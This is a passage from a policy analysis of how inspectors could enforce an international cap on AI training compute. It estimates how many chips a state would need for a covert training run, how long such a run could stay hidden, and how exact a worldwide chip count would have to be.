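| Llama 3.1 405B | 31,250 A100s | 15% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
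| GPT-5 | 46,080 H100s | 42% | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 75,296 H100s | 39% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The chip totals at the top of the table look low partly because the run is long and partly because of the number format. The H100 and GH200 rows up to GPT-4 imply that the chips reach 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak, whereas DeepSeek reached about 17 per cent. At DeepSeek's rate, the same results would take about 2.4 times as many chips, or roughly 75 H100s in the first row and 1,280 GH200s in the third.

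Even cluster-equivalent computation is lower than the number of operations the chips perform. Dividing it by the efficiency gives about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations for the 544 GH200s. Under a cap on operations performed, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP well before the 740 days are over.

### Passing a cap without matching the model

The quality adjustment is needed because the same amount of computation can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. The best balance is usually around 20 tokens of data per parameter, a ratio researchers call "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model used to establish it. Small sites have little memory, so they can hold only fairly small models. A large amount of computation then goes into training a small model on far more data than is ideal, and each additional token improves the model less.

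At 10²⁴ FLOP this hardly matters. At 10²⁵, the model is trained on seven times the ideal amount of data, and the run is worth only 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the last row, a model with 180 billion parameters is trained on 51 times the ideal amount. The run counts as 10²⁶ FLOP in cluster-equivalent terms, but a well-proportioned model trained in one cluster could be as good with 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is about the estimated training computation of GPT-4. A state that did this run would break a 10²⁶ FLOP cap without obtaining the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent.

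Under Rahman's speed assumptions, a single cluster of about 415 H100s could do 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 740 days as the split run, which uses 75,296.

The adjustment is probably too harsh for moderate imbalances. Developers often choose a smaller model and train it for longer because a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards, and Rahman calls the measure excessively pessimistic here. A state that planned to use its model heavily might not regard the 10²⁵ FLOP run as wasteful, but a 51-fold imbalance is much harder to explain as a deliberate choice.

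### Why the largest runs need so many chips

The last two rows of the table list an efficiency of around 40 per cent, but far more chips than that efficiency would require. At 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak and an efficiency of 39 per cent, 75,296 H100s would produce about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 740 days. The stated result is 10²⁶, about a fifteenth of that. The GPT-5 row has the same gap, but the five rows above it do not.

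Both of these runs divide the model's layers between sites, so every site has to pass intermediate results to another during each training step, not just at the end of a round. The most likely explanation is that the chips spend most of their time waiting for the network. Rahman's estimate for a slower connection is consistent with this. At 10 Mbps, a tenth of the bandwidth, a run with a divided model needs 49,312 GH200s to produce 10²⁵ FLOP, and the gap grows about sevenfold, to about 106 times. This explanation is an inference from the totals, and anyone relying on the 75,000 figure would need to confirm it in the model's code.

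If the chips are waiting for the network, better connections would remove much of the delay and reduce the number of chips needed. With no waiting and the same penalties, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would need only about 5,000 H100s. Faster links also help the smaller runs. Rahman finds that 256 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 1,000 Mbps, compared with 544 GH200s at 100 Mbps. A government could surely obtain better connections than a typical household, so an analyst should not treat 75,000 chips as the minimum for a split run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

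Better methods could also lower the number. *Agora* (2026), which appeared two months after Rahman's paper, describes a system that splits a model across consumer machines and trains it over the internet. The system cuts the data passed between layers by a factor of about 100, and its training loss stayed close to that of a comparable run in one place. If that result holds for much larger models, the penalty for dividing a model is smaller than Rahman assumed.

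### How far to trust the model

Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters. The scenarios involve models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, which came out after he first built his model, was a useful test because it did better than several of his original assumptions. He had expected developers to be able to compress each exchange by a factor of about 16 without much harm, and raised this to 150 after seeing the result.

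He describes his extrapolations as typically pessimistic, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb supports this. The rule divides efficiency by 1.5 for every eightfold increase in the number of copies. For the 34 copies in the 10²⁵ FLOP case, it gives a distribution efficiency of about 50 per cent, compared with his 37 per cent. Both estimates draw on experiments by Charles and colleagues, so they are not fully independent. His estimates for the largest runs are the least certain. With more conservative values for the penalty from dividing a model, the quality-adjusted result for some of these runs falls by almost half.

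Other assumptions favour the state. The scenarios leave out delays from failed or slow machines, although methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can reduce these. They also assume an unlimited supply of good training data. Rahman says the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has so far gathered from the open web, but his own figures suggest they would need even more. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 180-billion-parameter model on 51 times the ideal amount of data would take about 180 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A state would have to repeat its data many times, which makes the model worse in a way the quality adjustment does not cover.

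Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposed the 10²⁴ FLOP cap. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), he refers to the people who drafted the treaty as his colleagues. He has an interest in making their proposal workable, but he found a gap in it. All but the two largest chip totals also follow from the published inputs by simple arithmetic, so readers can check them.

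### Could a state accept the loss?

At the lower caps, a government that wanted the model could easily afford the extra chips needed to split the run between sites. On Rahman's assumptions about speed, a single cluster would need about 20 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 740 days and just under 200 to reach 10²⁵. Splitting the run raises these numbers to 32 and 544, and he estimates the hardware would cost $1.6 million and $31 million.

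A 10²⁶ FLOP run would take roughly 2,000 H100s in one cluster or 75,000 in small sites, a distribution efficiency of less than 3 per cent. The 75,000 chips would cost $3.8 billion, which a rich state could afford. But in a single cluster, or in a few sites with fast links, they could do about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time. The state would therefore have little reason to use small sites unless it thought larger ones were too likely to be found.

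The efficiency of a split run also depends on how quickly the state wants to finish. A shorter run needs more chips and, if the sites stay the same size, more copies of the model, which lowers the efficiency. The 37 per cent for 10²⁵ FLOP applies to a run of about two years, so an analyst who used it for a 90-day run would underestimate the number of chips.

As with utilisation, it is safer to assume a high efficiency (0.95 or 1) when setting a tolerance, because a state might bring its chips together. Lower values are useful when there is good evidence that the missing chips are scattered and poorly connected.

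## Estimating how long a covert run could last

The last input to the estimate is how long the run could last. A state gains little from a run so long that the model is out of date when training ends, and each extra month gives inspectors, satellites and informants another chance to find the site. A short formula gives a rough value for the longest useful run. It is much harder to estimate how long the site could stay hidden, because there is no record of covert training runs.

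### When a longer run stops being worthwhile

Suppose a state wants the best model it can have by a certain date. It can begin now and train until then, or wait and train for a shorter time with faster chips, better methods and a larger budget. A run mostly keeps the chips and methods it began with, so an early start has a cost. Rahman uses a model of this choice that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022. If hardware, software and spending together improve at a rate g per year, a run of T years that ends on the chosen date is worth

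T × e^(−gT)

years of training with the resources available on that date. The first factor grows as the run gets longer. The second shrinks, because a longer run must start earlier, with worse resources. The product rises until gT reaches 1 and then falls, so the longest useful run is

T = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth).

A project that trained for longer would lose to one that started later. The growth rates have to be natural logarithms, so an improvement of 50 per cent a year is entered as ln(1.5), or 0.405.

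| | Growth per year today | Logarithm | Growth assumed under an agreement | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (FLOP/s per dollar) | 37% | 0.315 | 6% | 0.058 |
| Software (training methods) | 200% | 1.099 | 50% | 0.405 |
| Spending on the largest runs | 250% | 1.253 | 3% | 0.030 |
| Sum | | 2.67 | | 0.49 |
| Longest useful run | | 4.5 months | | 740 days |

Rahman chose the slower rates after corresponding with Scher and colleagues. Their treaty is meant to stop progress in chips and methods completely, but he considers a partial slowdown more realistic. He assumes that spending grows at the same rate as the wider economy. For a less restrictive agreement, he expects the limit to fall between the two results.

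A longer run needs far fewer chips. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 800 H100-years, it needs about 2,130 H100s for 4.5 months or 395 for 740 days. An analyst who entered the slower rates as plain percentages would get 619 days instead of 740 and overestimate the chips needed by about a fifth.

The 740-day limit is also less sharp than it looks. By the same formula, a run half that long, started a year later, is worth 82 per cent as much as the best one, and a run twice as long is worth 74 per cent as much. At these growth rates, a state could sensibly choose any length from about one year to four.

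Software accounts for four-fifths of the slower total, and its growth rate is the hardest of the three to predict. An agreement can control chip factories, but researchers can improve training methods with small experiments and good ideas. The table below varies only the software rate and keeps hardware and spending at Rahman's slower rates.

| Software improvement per year | Longest useful run | H100s needed for 10²⁵ FLOP |
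|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4 years | 70 |
| 10% | 5.5 years | 150 |
| 25% | 3.2 years | 250 |
| 50% | 2.0 years | 395 |
| 100% | 1.3 years | 625 |
| 200% (today's rate) | 10 months | 950 |

A ban on research into training methods would slow everyone down, but it would therefore also make a long run on a few hundred chips worthwhile. The top row is unrealistic, since many of the chips would fail within 11 years, but the rows for 10 and 25 per cent describe what a fairly successful ban might achieve.

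The formula may not quite fit a covert project. It assumes that a state that waits can buy more and better chips, which a good inventory would prevent. With a fixed stock of hidden chips, the only reason to wait is better software. If software improves by 50 per cent a year, the limit rises from 740 to about 900 days. The state might also adopt some new methods partway through the run, which would reduce the disadvantage of starting early.

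The limit applies to the model's value, not its FLOP count, so a state that only wanted to exceed the cap could keep training for as long as its chips worked.

### What satellites and power records can find

Koopmanschap and Barten give the most specific estimate of what outsiders can detect. They conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw about 10 MW, are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect. The computation column in the table assumes 740 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

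| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Computation in 740 days | If nobody hides the site | If a state hides it deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | detectable | difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | mostly detectable | may stay hidden |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | hard to distinguish from other buildings | likely to stay hidden from satellites |
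| 100 | 0.1 MW | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | no distinctive outward sign | likely to stay hidden from satellites |

Satellites can pick out the larger sites mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW facility fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling normally found only on much larger buildings. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A 0.1 MW facility fits in a 12-metre container.

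Satellites are therefore of little help in enforcing the lower caps. A 740-day run needs about 40 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, about 395 to reach 10²⁵ and about 4,000 to reach 10²⁶, all less than half the number at which detection becomes likely. Only the 10²⁷ FLOP cap would require a site large enough to see, with about 39,500 H100s, but Koopmanschap and Barten say a deliberately hidden site in that size range cannot be ruled out.

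The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin because it rests on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. With only four small sites in the test, a program that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

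Nobody has yet tested methods that rely on public information in a complete search for AI chips. Epoch AI has used public documents and satellite images to locate the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a determined search would find more, but much work remains even where owners have little reason to hide their chips.

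Electricity records narrow the search for a covert run but can't identify the site on their own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines, factories and large hospitals also draw power steadily day and night. In the United States alone, the government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as the smallest of these.

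The power limit will probably stay useful for longer than the limit in H100-equivalents, because satellites can detect signs of heat but not computing speed. By Nvidia's figures, a 10 MW site could hold about 4,000 Rubin chips, which equal 16,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A site with the newest chips could therefore do 60 per cent more work than an equally visible site with H100s.

### Inspections, informants and the nuclear record

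Short-notice inspections can confirm a suspicion but are a poor way to search. Rahman cites as a precedent the arrangement that let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year. If inspectors chose 18 sites a year at random from the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, they would have a 1 to 5 per cent annual chance of visiting a particular one. For sites above 0.1 MW, the chance would be less than 0.2 per cent. Inspectors therefore need leads, and many of the best leads come from people.

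A covert run needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman argues that splitting a run between hundreds of sites increases this risk because it takes more staff than a single data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that smaller sites each employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Splitting a run may therefore make each site harder to detect while increasing the total number of people who know something about the project.

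Governments can also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and its programme has recovered billions of dollars. By the time Rahman wrote, the Senate had passed a bill to create a similar scheme for violations of chip export rules.

These examples come from a country where informants have legal protection. Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against companies and other private groups but low against states, because one government's programme can't easily reach people inside another's secret project. He also expects large purchases of AI hardware by private firms in market economies to be easy to detect. Neither method offers much assurance about a government that controls its own suppliers and can imprison anyone who talks.

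A project with more staff is more likely to be exposed. To use an invented rate, if each worker had a one in a thousand chance of reporting the project each year, independently of the others, a project with 50 workers would have about a 5 per cent chance of exposure in a year and one with 1,000 workers about 63 per cent. In practice, workers' decisions are linked, because loyalty or fear may keep a whole workforce silent, and one defector can bring records that expose everyone.

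Secret nuclear projects give some idea of how long a state can hide a large technical effort. Israel began building its reactor at Dimona around 1958, and the US government made it public in December 1960. Iran had been building its enrichment plant at Natanz for about two years when an exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002. Syria worked on a reactor for about six years before Israel bombed it in 2007. Iraq pursued enrichment in secret for most of the 1980s, and inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

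Those four projects stayed hidden for a total of about 21 years before they were discovered, which gives a rate of about 0.19 discoveries per year. Iraq's programme came to light because Iraq lost a war. Leaving out that discovery but keeping the programme's ten hidden years lowers the rate to 0.14. A reasonable range from these cases is 0.15 to 0.2 per year.

This is a very rough guide. Four famous cases are not a representative sample, and the list omits any project that nobody ever discovered, which makes the rate look too high. But foreign governments sometimes knew about a site well before the public did, so the rate that matters to the parties could be higher. Modern satellites are also better than those of 1960 or 1990, though a hall of computers is easier to mistake for something ordinary than a reactor is.

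### An illustrative model of detection

The model below is an illustration. It shows how the answer depends on the assumptions, and its detection rates are not measurements. If a covert run faces a constant detection rate of h per year, the chance that it finishes before anyone detects it is

e^(−hT),

where T is again the length of the run in years.

| Detection rate per year | 90-day run | One-year run | 740-day run |
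|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 61% | 36% |
| 1 | 78% | 37% | 13% |
| 2 | 61% | 14% | 2% |

At the detection rates the nuclear cases suggest, a state would have about a two-in-three chance or better of finishing a 740-day run undetected. To detect such a run with 90 per cent probability, the figure the IAEA used for a high chance of detection, the parties would need a detection rate of about 1.14 per year, roughly six times the rate from the nuclear cases. For a 90-day run, they would need a rate of 9.3 per year, which means detecting covert runs in less than six weeks on average.

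Unless detection is much better than it was for nuclear projects, continuing a covert run will stop being useful before the run is detected. A cautious estimate should therefore assume a run of about two years. If the parties plan for a six-month run but the state trains for two years, they will tolerate about four times as many missing chips as the state needs.

A constant rate also doesn't show how much more visible a project becomes as it grows. If the detection rate rises in proportion to the number of chips, doubling the chips doubles the rate but halves the time, so the chance of finishing depends only on the chip-years. If the rate grows more slowly than the number of chips, as it might if most of the risk comes from a few senior people whose number doesn't depend on the size of the site, a short run on many chips is safer for the state. If the rate jumps once a site is large enough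 for satellites to spot, the state does better to stay below that size and train for longer.

The next table shows these possibilities for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 8,000 H100-years. All three rules assume a detection rate of 0.3 per year for 8,000 chips at one site. The bottom three rows add a year of preparation, during which the chips are already in place and face the same risk of detection.

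| How the detection rate grows | 32,000 chips for three months | 8,000 chips for one year | 4,000 chips for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the chips | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| With the square root of the chips | 86% | 74% | 65% |
| In proportion, plus 2 per year above 10,000 chips | 45% | 74% | 74% |
| In proportion, with preparation | 22% | 55% | 64% |
| Square root, with preparation | 47% | 55% | 53% |
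| In proportion, plus 2 per year above 10,000 chips, with preparation | 2% | 55% | 64% |

Preparation time removes most of the advantage of a fast run. A site with 32,000 chips that takes a year to set up is exposed to detection for 15 months to train for three. A short run is attractive only if the state can prepare quickly or finish preparing before inspections begin. Preparing before inspections is realistic because governments usually negotiate for a long time before they sign an agreement. It also matches the cautious assumption that a violator is well prepared, in which case the upper three rows apply.

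Rahman reaches a similar conclusion without assigning rates. He notes that whistleblowing and intelligence gathering are more effective against long operations, which gives violators a reason to hurry, but that a faster operation has more sites, costs more and is easier to see. He expects at least some violators, including those training the most capable models, to continue their runs for as long as the usefulness limit allows.

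He also says that his configurations would exceed the thresholds by wide margins even in six months. This is true only for some pairings of configuration and threshold. Six months is about a quarter of 740 days, so the 544 chips that reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the full period would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, which is well above the treaty draft's cap but below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for which he sized the configuration.

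The detection rate is unlikely to stay constant. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden capacity only once, at the start of the agreement. Most of the risk would then come in the first months, and a project that survived that search might be fairly safe afterwards. If the search has a 50 per cent chance of finding the site and the detection rate afterwards is 0.1 per year, a 740-day run has a 41 per cent chance of going undetected. The parties would gain more from doubling the effort in the first search than from slightly better monitoring in the years after it.

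Detecting a run does not stop it until someone acts. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response out of their analysis, but inspectors may need months to confirm a suspicion, and the parties may need longer to agree on what to do. The run can continue during that time. The IAEA sets its timeliness goals to leave time to act after a discovery.

A state can also benefit from an unfinished run. A run planned to use ten times the cap passes the cap after a tenth of the planned time, and the state can keep the latest checkpoint. If such a run is planned to last 740 days and the detection rate is 1 per year, the chance of finishing undetected is only 13 per cent, but the chance of passing the cap undetected is 82 per cent. An agreement that relies on interrupting long runs would also have to make the state give up the partly trained model.

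### The covert project in Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, includes the most ambitious attempt so far to model a whole covert programme. Its recommended course, Plan A, is an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* assumes that each side will try to cheat, and examines how much computing capacity a state could divert before the agreement and what it could achieve with it.

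In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The scenario's median estimate of what a state could divert, before allowing for detection, is 1.5 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, 500,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 58 days. A project of that size would have ample time to violate any of the proposed caps.

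Plan A calculates that a state that hid 1.5 per cent of its computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Scott Alexander, who wrote that essay, also wrote some of the scenario's text, so his account is well informed but not independent.

The 58 days is for a single training run, while the decade is for gaining a decisive advantage, which would take many runs and a great deal of research. The scenario assumes that computation drives most of that progress, so a covert project with a quarter of one per cent of the world's chips would advance slowly. The plan also holds back better training methods so that the covert project cannot copy them to make up for its lack of chips.

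A longer programme gives the other side more time to find it. At a detection rate of 0.15 to 0.2 per year, the chance of staying hidden for ten years is only 14 to 22 per cent, compared with 67 to 74 per cent for 740 days. Hardware failures would also reduce capacity. If 11 of every 100 working chips failed permanently each year, a pessimistic assumption, only about a third would still work after ten years. Plan A's risk from hidden chips may therefore be smaller than the size of the stock suggests, even though the same stock could breach a training cap almost at once.

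The state may not need to hide for that long, because the agreement could fail. Alexander treats collapse as the biggest danger of moving slowly. He notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades. After a collapse, a covert project could continue openly with whatever lead it had gained.

*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of suggestions for further research, says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing and that their model remains substantially uncertain. Larsen thinks further work could improve the analysis considerably and identify more ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects. The estimates are best read as the considered judgement of a small group.

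Critics have concentrated on the assumption that a project needs many chips. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's release of Plan A, one commenter argued that researchers will probably find a method efficient enough to build a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted strict limits on publishing research, whereas Plan A makes all AI research public. Others replied that the plan tries to slow progress in methods, and that about 90 per cent of that progress depends on large amounts of computation. They gave no evidence for that figure, but if it is right, a sudden breakthrough is unlikely.

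Another participant first dismissed the danger, then changed their mind after noticing that Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow while it suppresses better methods. A breakthrough would then have a larger effect because more chips would be ready to use it. This is a serious objection to Plan A in particular, and some participants preferred an agreement that limited chips instead because it would leave less capacity to exploit a new method.

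The first commenter proposed that American and Chinese officials monitor each other's laboratories but publish nothing. Both governments would then learn about an efficient method at the same time. The weakness of this secrecy, as another commenter pointed out, is that each government could use the method covertly, with more chips and knowledge than any private group. If the method needed only a few hundred chips, the project would fit in a site that satellites would probably miss.

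## From chip-years to a tolerance for missing chips

Every input to the formula now has a plausible range, and the table combines them into a number of chips under three sets of assumptions. In the low estimate, a state with good engineers gathers its chips in one cluster and trains for two years. In the high estimate, a less skilled state trains at scattered sites for six months. The figures are in H100s and cover only the final run.

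| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Distribution efficiency | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Length of run | two years | one year | six months |
| **H100s for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP** | 20 | 130 | 710 |
| **10²⁵ FLOP** | 200 | 1,300 | 7,100 |
| **10²⁶ FLOP** | 2,000 | 13,000 | 71,000 |
| **10²⁷ FLOP** | 20,000 | 130,000 | 710,000 |

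In the middle estimate, each H100 delivers 990 trillion × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 238 trillion useful FLOP/s. That is 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so a year-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 1,330 chips.

The high estimate is about 36 times the low one at every cap. Run length accounts for a factor of 4, distribution efficiency for 3.3, number format for 2 and utilisation for 1.3. Faster chips would lower all the counts. In 8-bit arithmetic, about 8,800 B200s or 2,300 Rubins have the same peak speed as 20,000 H100s.

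### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle estimate for a 10²⁵ FLOP cap and changes one input at a time. The utilisation range is wider than in the three estimates, to cover the best and worst operators.

| Input changed | Range | H100s needed | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 130 to 133,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiplier for work around the run | 1.3 to 10 | 1,730 to 13,300 | 7.7 |
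| Length of run | two years to six months | 670 to 2,670 | 4 |
| Distribution efficiency | 1 to 0.3 | 800 to 2,670 | 3.3 |
| Utilisation | 50% to 20% | 1,070 to 2,670 | 2.5 |
| Number format | 8-bit to 16-bit | 670 to 1,330 | 2 |

The cap affects the number of chips needed more than any other factor, but it is no longer uncertain once the parties agree on it. They also have to decide how large a violation to plan for. If they care only about runs at ten times the cap, the number of chips needed rises tenfold, so the low estimate for a 10²⁴ FLOP cap becomes 200 H100s.

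The multiplier for experiments and post-training has the next widest range. With a multiplier of 1.3, the low estimates become 26, 260, 2,600 and 26,000 H100s, and with a multiplier of 10, the high estimates become 7,100, 71,000, 710,000 and 7.1 million. The last figure is more than a third of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, far more than anyone could plausibly hide. A state may not need that much extra work, so a tolerance should not be based on the larger multiplier.

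Inspectors can influence run length more than any other input. If better detection cut the longest run that could escape notice from two years to six months, the low estimate for a 10²⁷ FLOP cap would rise from 20,000 H100s to 80,000. The parties could then tolerate four times as many missing chips without improving the inventory.

### Why a cautious inspector uses the low estimate

Suppose the parties agree on a 10²⁶ FLOP cap and base their tolerance on the high estimate, 71,000 H100s. If the state can meet the assumptions of the low estimate, it needs only 2,000 to reach the cap. With 71,000 it could do 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, 35 times the cap, without enough chips missing to trigger an investigation.

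Setting the tolerance too low is a less serious mistake than setting it too high. If the parties tolerate 2,000 missing chips when the state would need 71,000 for a run, inspectors will spend time on shortfalls too small to support one. That costs money and may cause quarrels, but the parties can raise the tolerance later. If they set it too high, they may never recover the chips that went missing in the meantime.

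Inspectors also can't check most of the assumptions behind the high estimate, such as where the missing chips are or how good the engineers are, and both can change over two years.

The low estimates assume 40 per cent utilisation of the 8-bit peak, which nobody has publicly demonstrated. DeepSeek reached about 17 per cent, and at that rate the low estimates would be 46, 460, 4,600 and 46,000 H100s. Training in 16-bit at 40 per cent utilisation would take 40, 400, 4,000 and 40,000. Parties who want a tolerance based on demonstrated performance could therefore roughly double the low estimates.

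The low estimate isn't a minimum, however. A four-year run would halve it, and 50 per cent utilisation would lower it by a fifth.

### How many chips there are

Whether inspectors could enforce such a tolerance depends on how many chips they have to count. The best public count began with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Because public sales data are fragmented, Epoch combined earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Its first total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

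Koopmanschap and Barten use a later total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, though they describe it as a number of chips. ChinaTalk quotes the total as 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which also implies a total of about 20 million. The total is based on 8-bit speeds.

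The 20.2 million figure is from around the end of 2025, so it is already old. Epoch AI finds that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. At that rate, it would reach about 67 million by the end of 2026. Negotiators should use the latest data instead of this projection. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists an update to the sales database on 24 November 2026.

The table expresses the three estimates as shares of the 20.2 million.

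| Training cap | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.0001% | 0.0007% | 0.0035% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.035% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.35% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

On the low estimate, inspectors could miss at most one in a million of the world's H100-equivalents if they were enforcing a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, and one in a thousand for a 10²⁷ FLOP cap. An error of 0.2 per cent, which would be normal at a uranium enrichment plant, would amount to about 40,000 H100-equivalents in a worldwide count, twice the low estimate for the 10²⁷ FLOP cap.

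The task also gets harder each year if production continues, because the stock grows while the number of H100s needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP run stays the same. The 20,000 that a well-prepared state needs would be only 0.03 per cent of a stock of 67 million. If the parties fixed the tolerance at 0.1 per cent, 67,000 H100-equivalents could be missing, more than three times what that state needs.

### How exact the count would have to be

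Random counting errors push the tolerance below the number of chips a state needs. Suppose honest errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of s. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors can raise an alarm only when the shortfall exceeds 1.64s. To have a 90 per cent chance of noticing that a state has taken 20,000 H100s, that number must be at least another 1.28s above the alarm level. These are the error rates that the IAEA used where it wanted a high chance of detection. The requirement is therefore

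s ≤ 20,000 ÷ (1.64 + 1.28) ≈ 6,800 H100-equivalents,

or about 0.034 per cent of the 20.2 million. The alarm level, which is the actual tolerance, would be about 11,200. For a 10²⁶ FLOP cap, the standard deviation could be no more than about 680 and the tolerance would be about 1,120.

Public estimates are far less exact than this. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. That interval covers a single company that publishes its power capacity, yet its width is 47 times the low estimate for a 10²⁷ FLOP cap.

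Inspectors with access to company records would do much better, but they would probably still count too few chips, because owners are more likely to discard chips without a record than to acquire chips that no manufacturer sold. If owners lost track of 1 per cent of the stock in this way each year, an invented but modest rate, the shortfall would grow by about 200,000 H100-equivalents annually. The parties would have to reduce this error through record-keeping, because a tolerance high enough to allow for it would leave a state enough chips for a run above any of the proposed caps.

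### Chips without a known owner

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each manufacturer's sales among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It repeats the calculation with many plausible values for each uncertain figure and reports the median. Chips that a company rents from a cloud provider count as the provider's.

Ownership of AI chips is highly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents have an identified owner. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, which appear in the data as one group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

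Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, so the limit does not rule out a hidden run of that size. The limit is also based on a judgement about how much researchers could trace, and no separate calculation supports it.

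But public researchers often can't trace a chip simply because its owner has not published anything about it. Epoch AI's list of known GPU clusters covered only 10 to 20 per cent of computing power in early 2025. It included about 43 per cent of Meta's, 10 per cent of the capacity at Amazon's cloud business and none of Apple's. It covered less than 4 per cent of Google's own AI chips, although Google is a well-known owner with no obvious need to hide them from an inspector.

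Inspectors would have much better evidence. Manufacturers know where they sent their chips, the law could require owners to declare the chips they have, and inspectors could visit to check. Epoch AI warns that its estimates are no substitute for proprietary industry research, which relies on nonpublic information.

Sales records have gaps too. A manufacturer may sell chips to a company that assembles servers and resells them, so inspectors might need records from several companies to trace a chip to its final owner. Public estimates of the world's stock also exclude unsold chips in manufacturers' warehouses. An agreement would have to count these separately, but the warehouses are easy to inspect.

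### What smuggling estimates add

Smuggling is the clearest evidence that large numbers of chips can disappear from records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and slightly more than the 615,000 that Epoch AI estimates Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, was using at the time.

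The researchers made two estimates and combined them. One starts from criminal cases and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or missing. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Few of the allegations have been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

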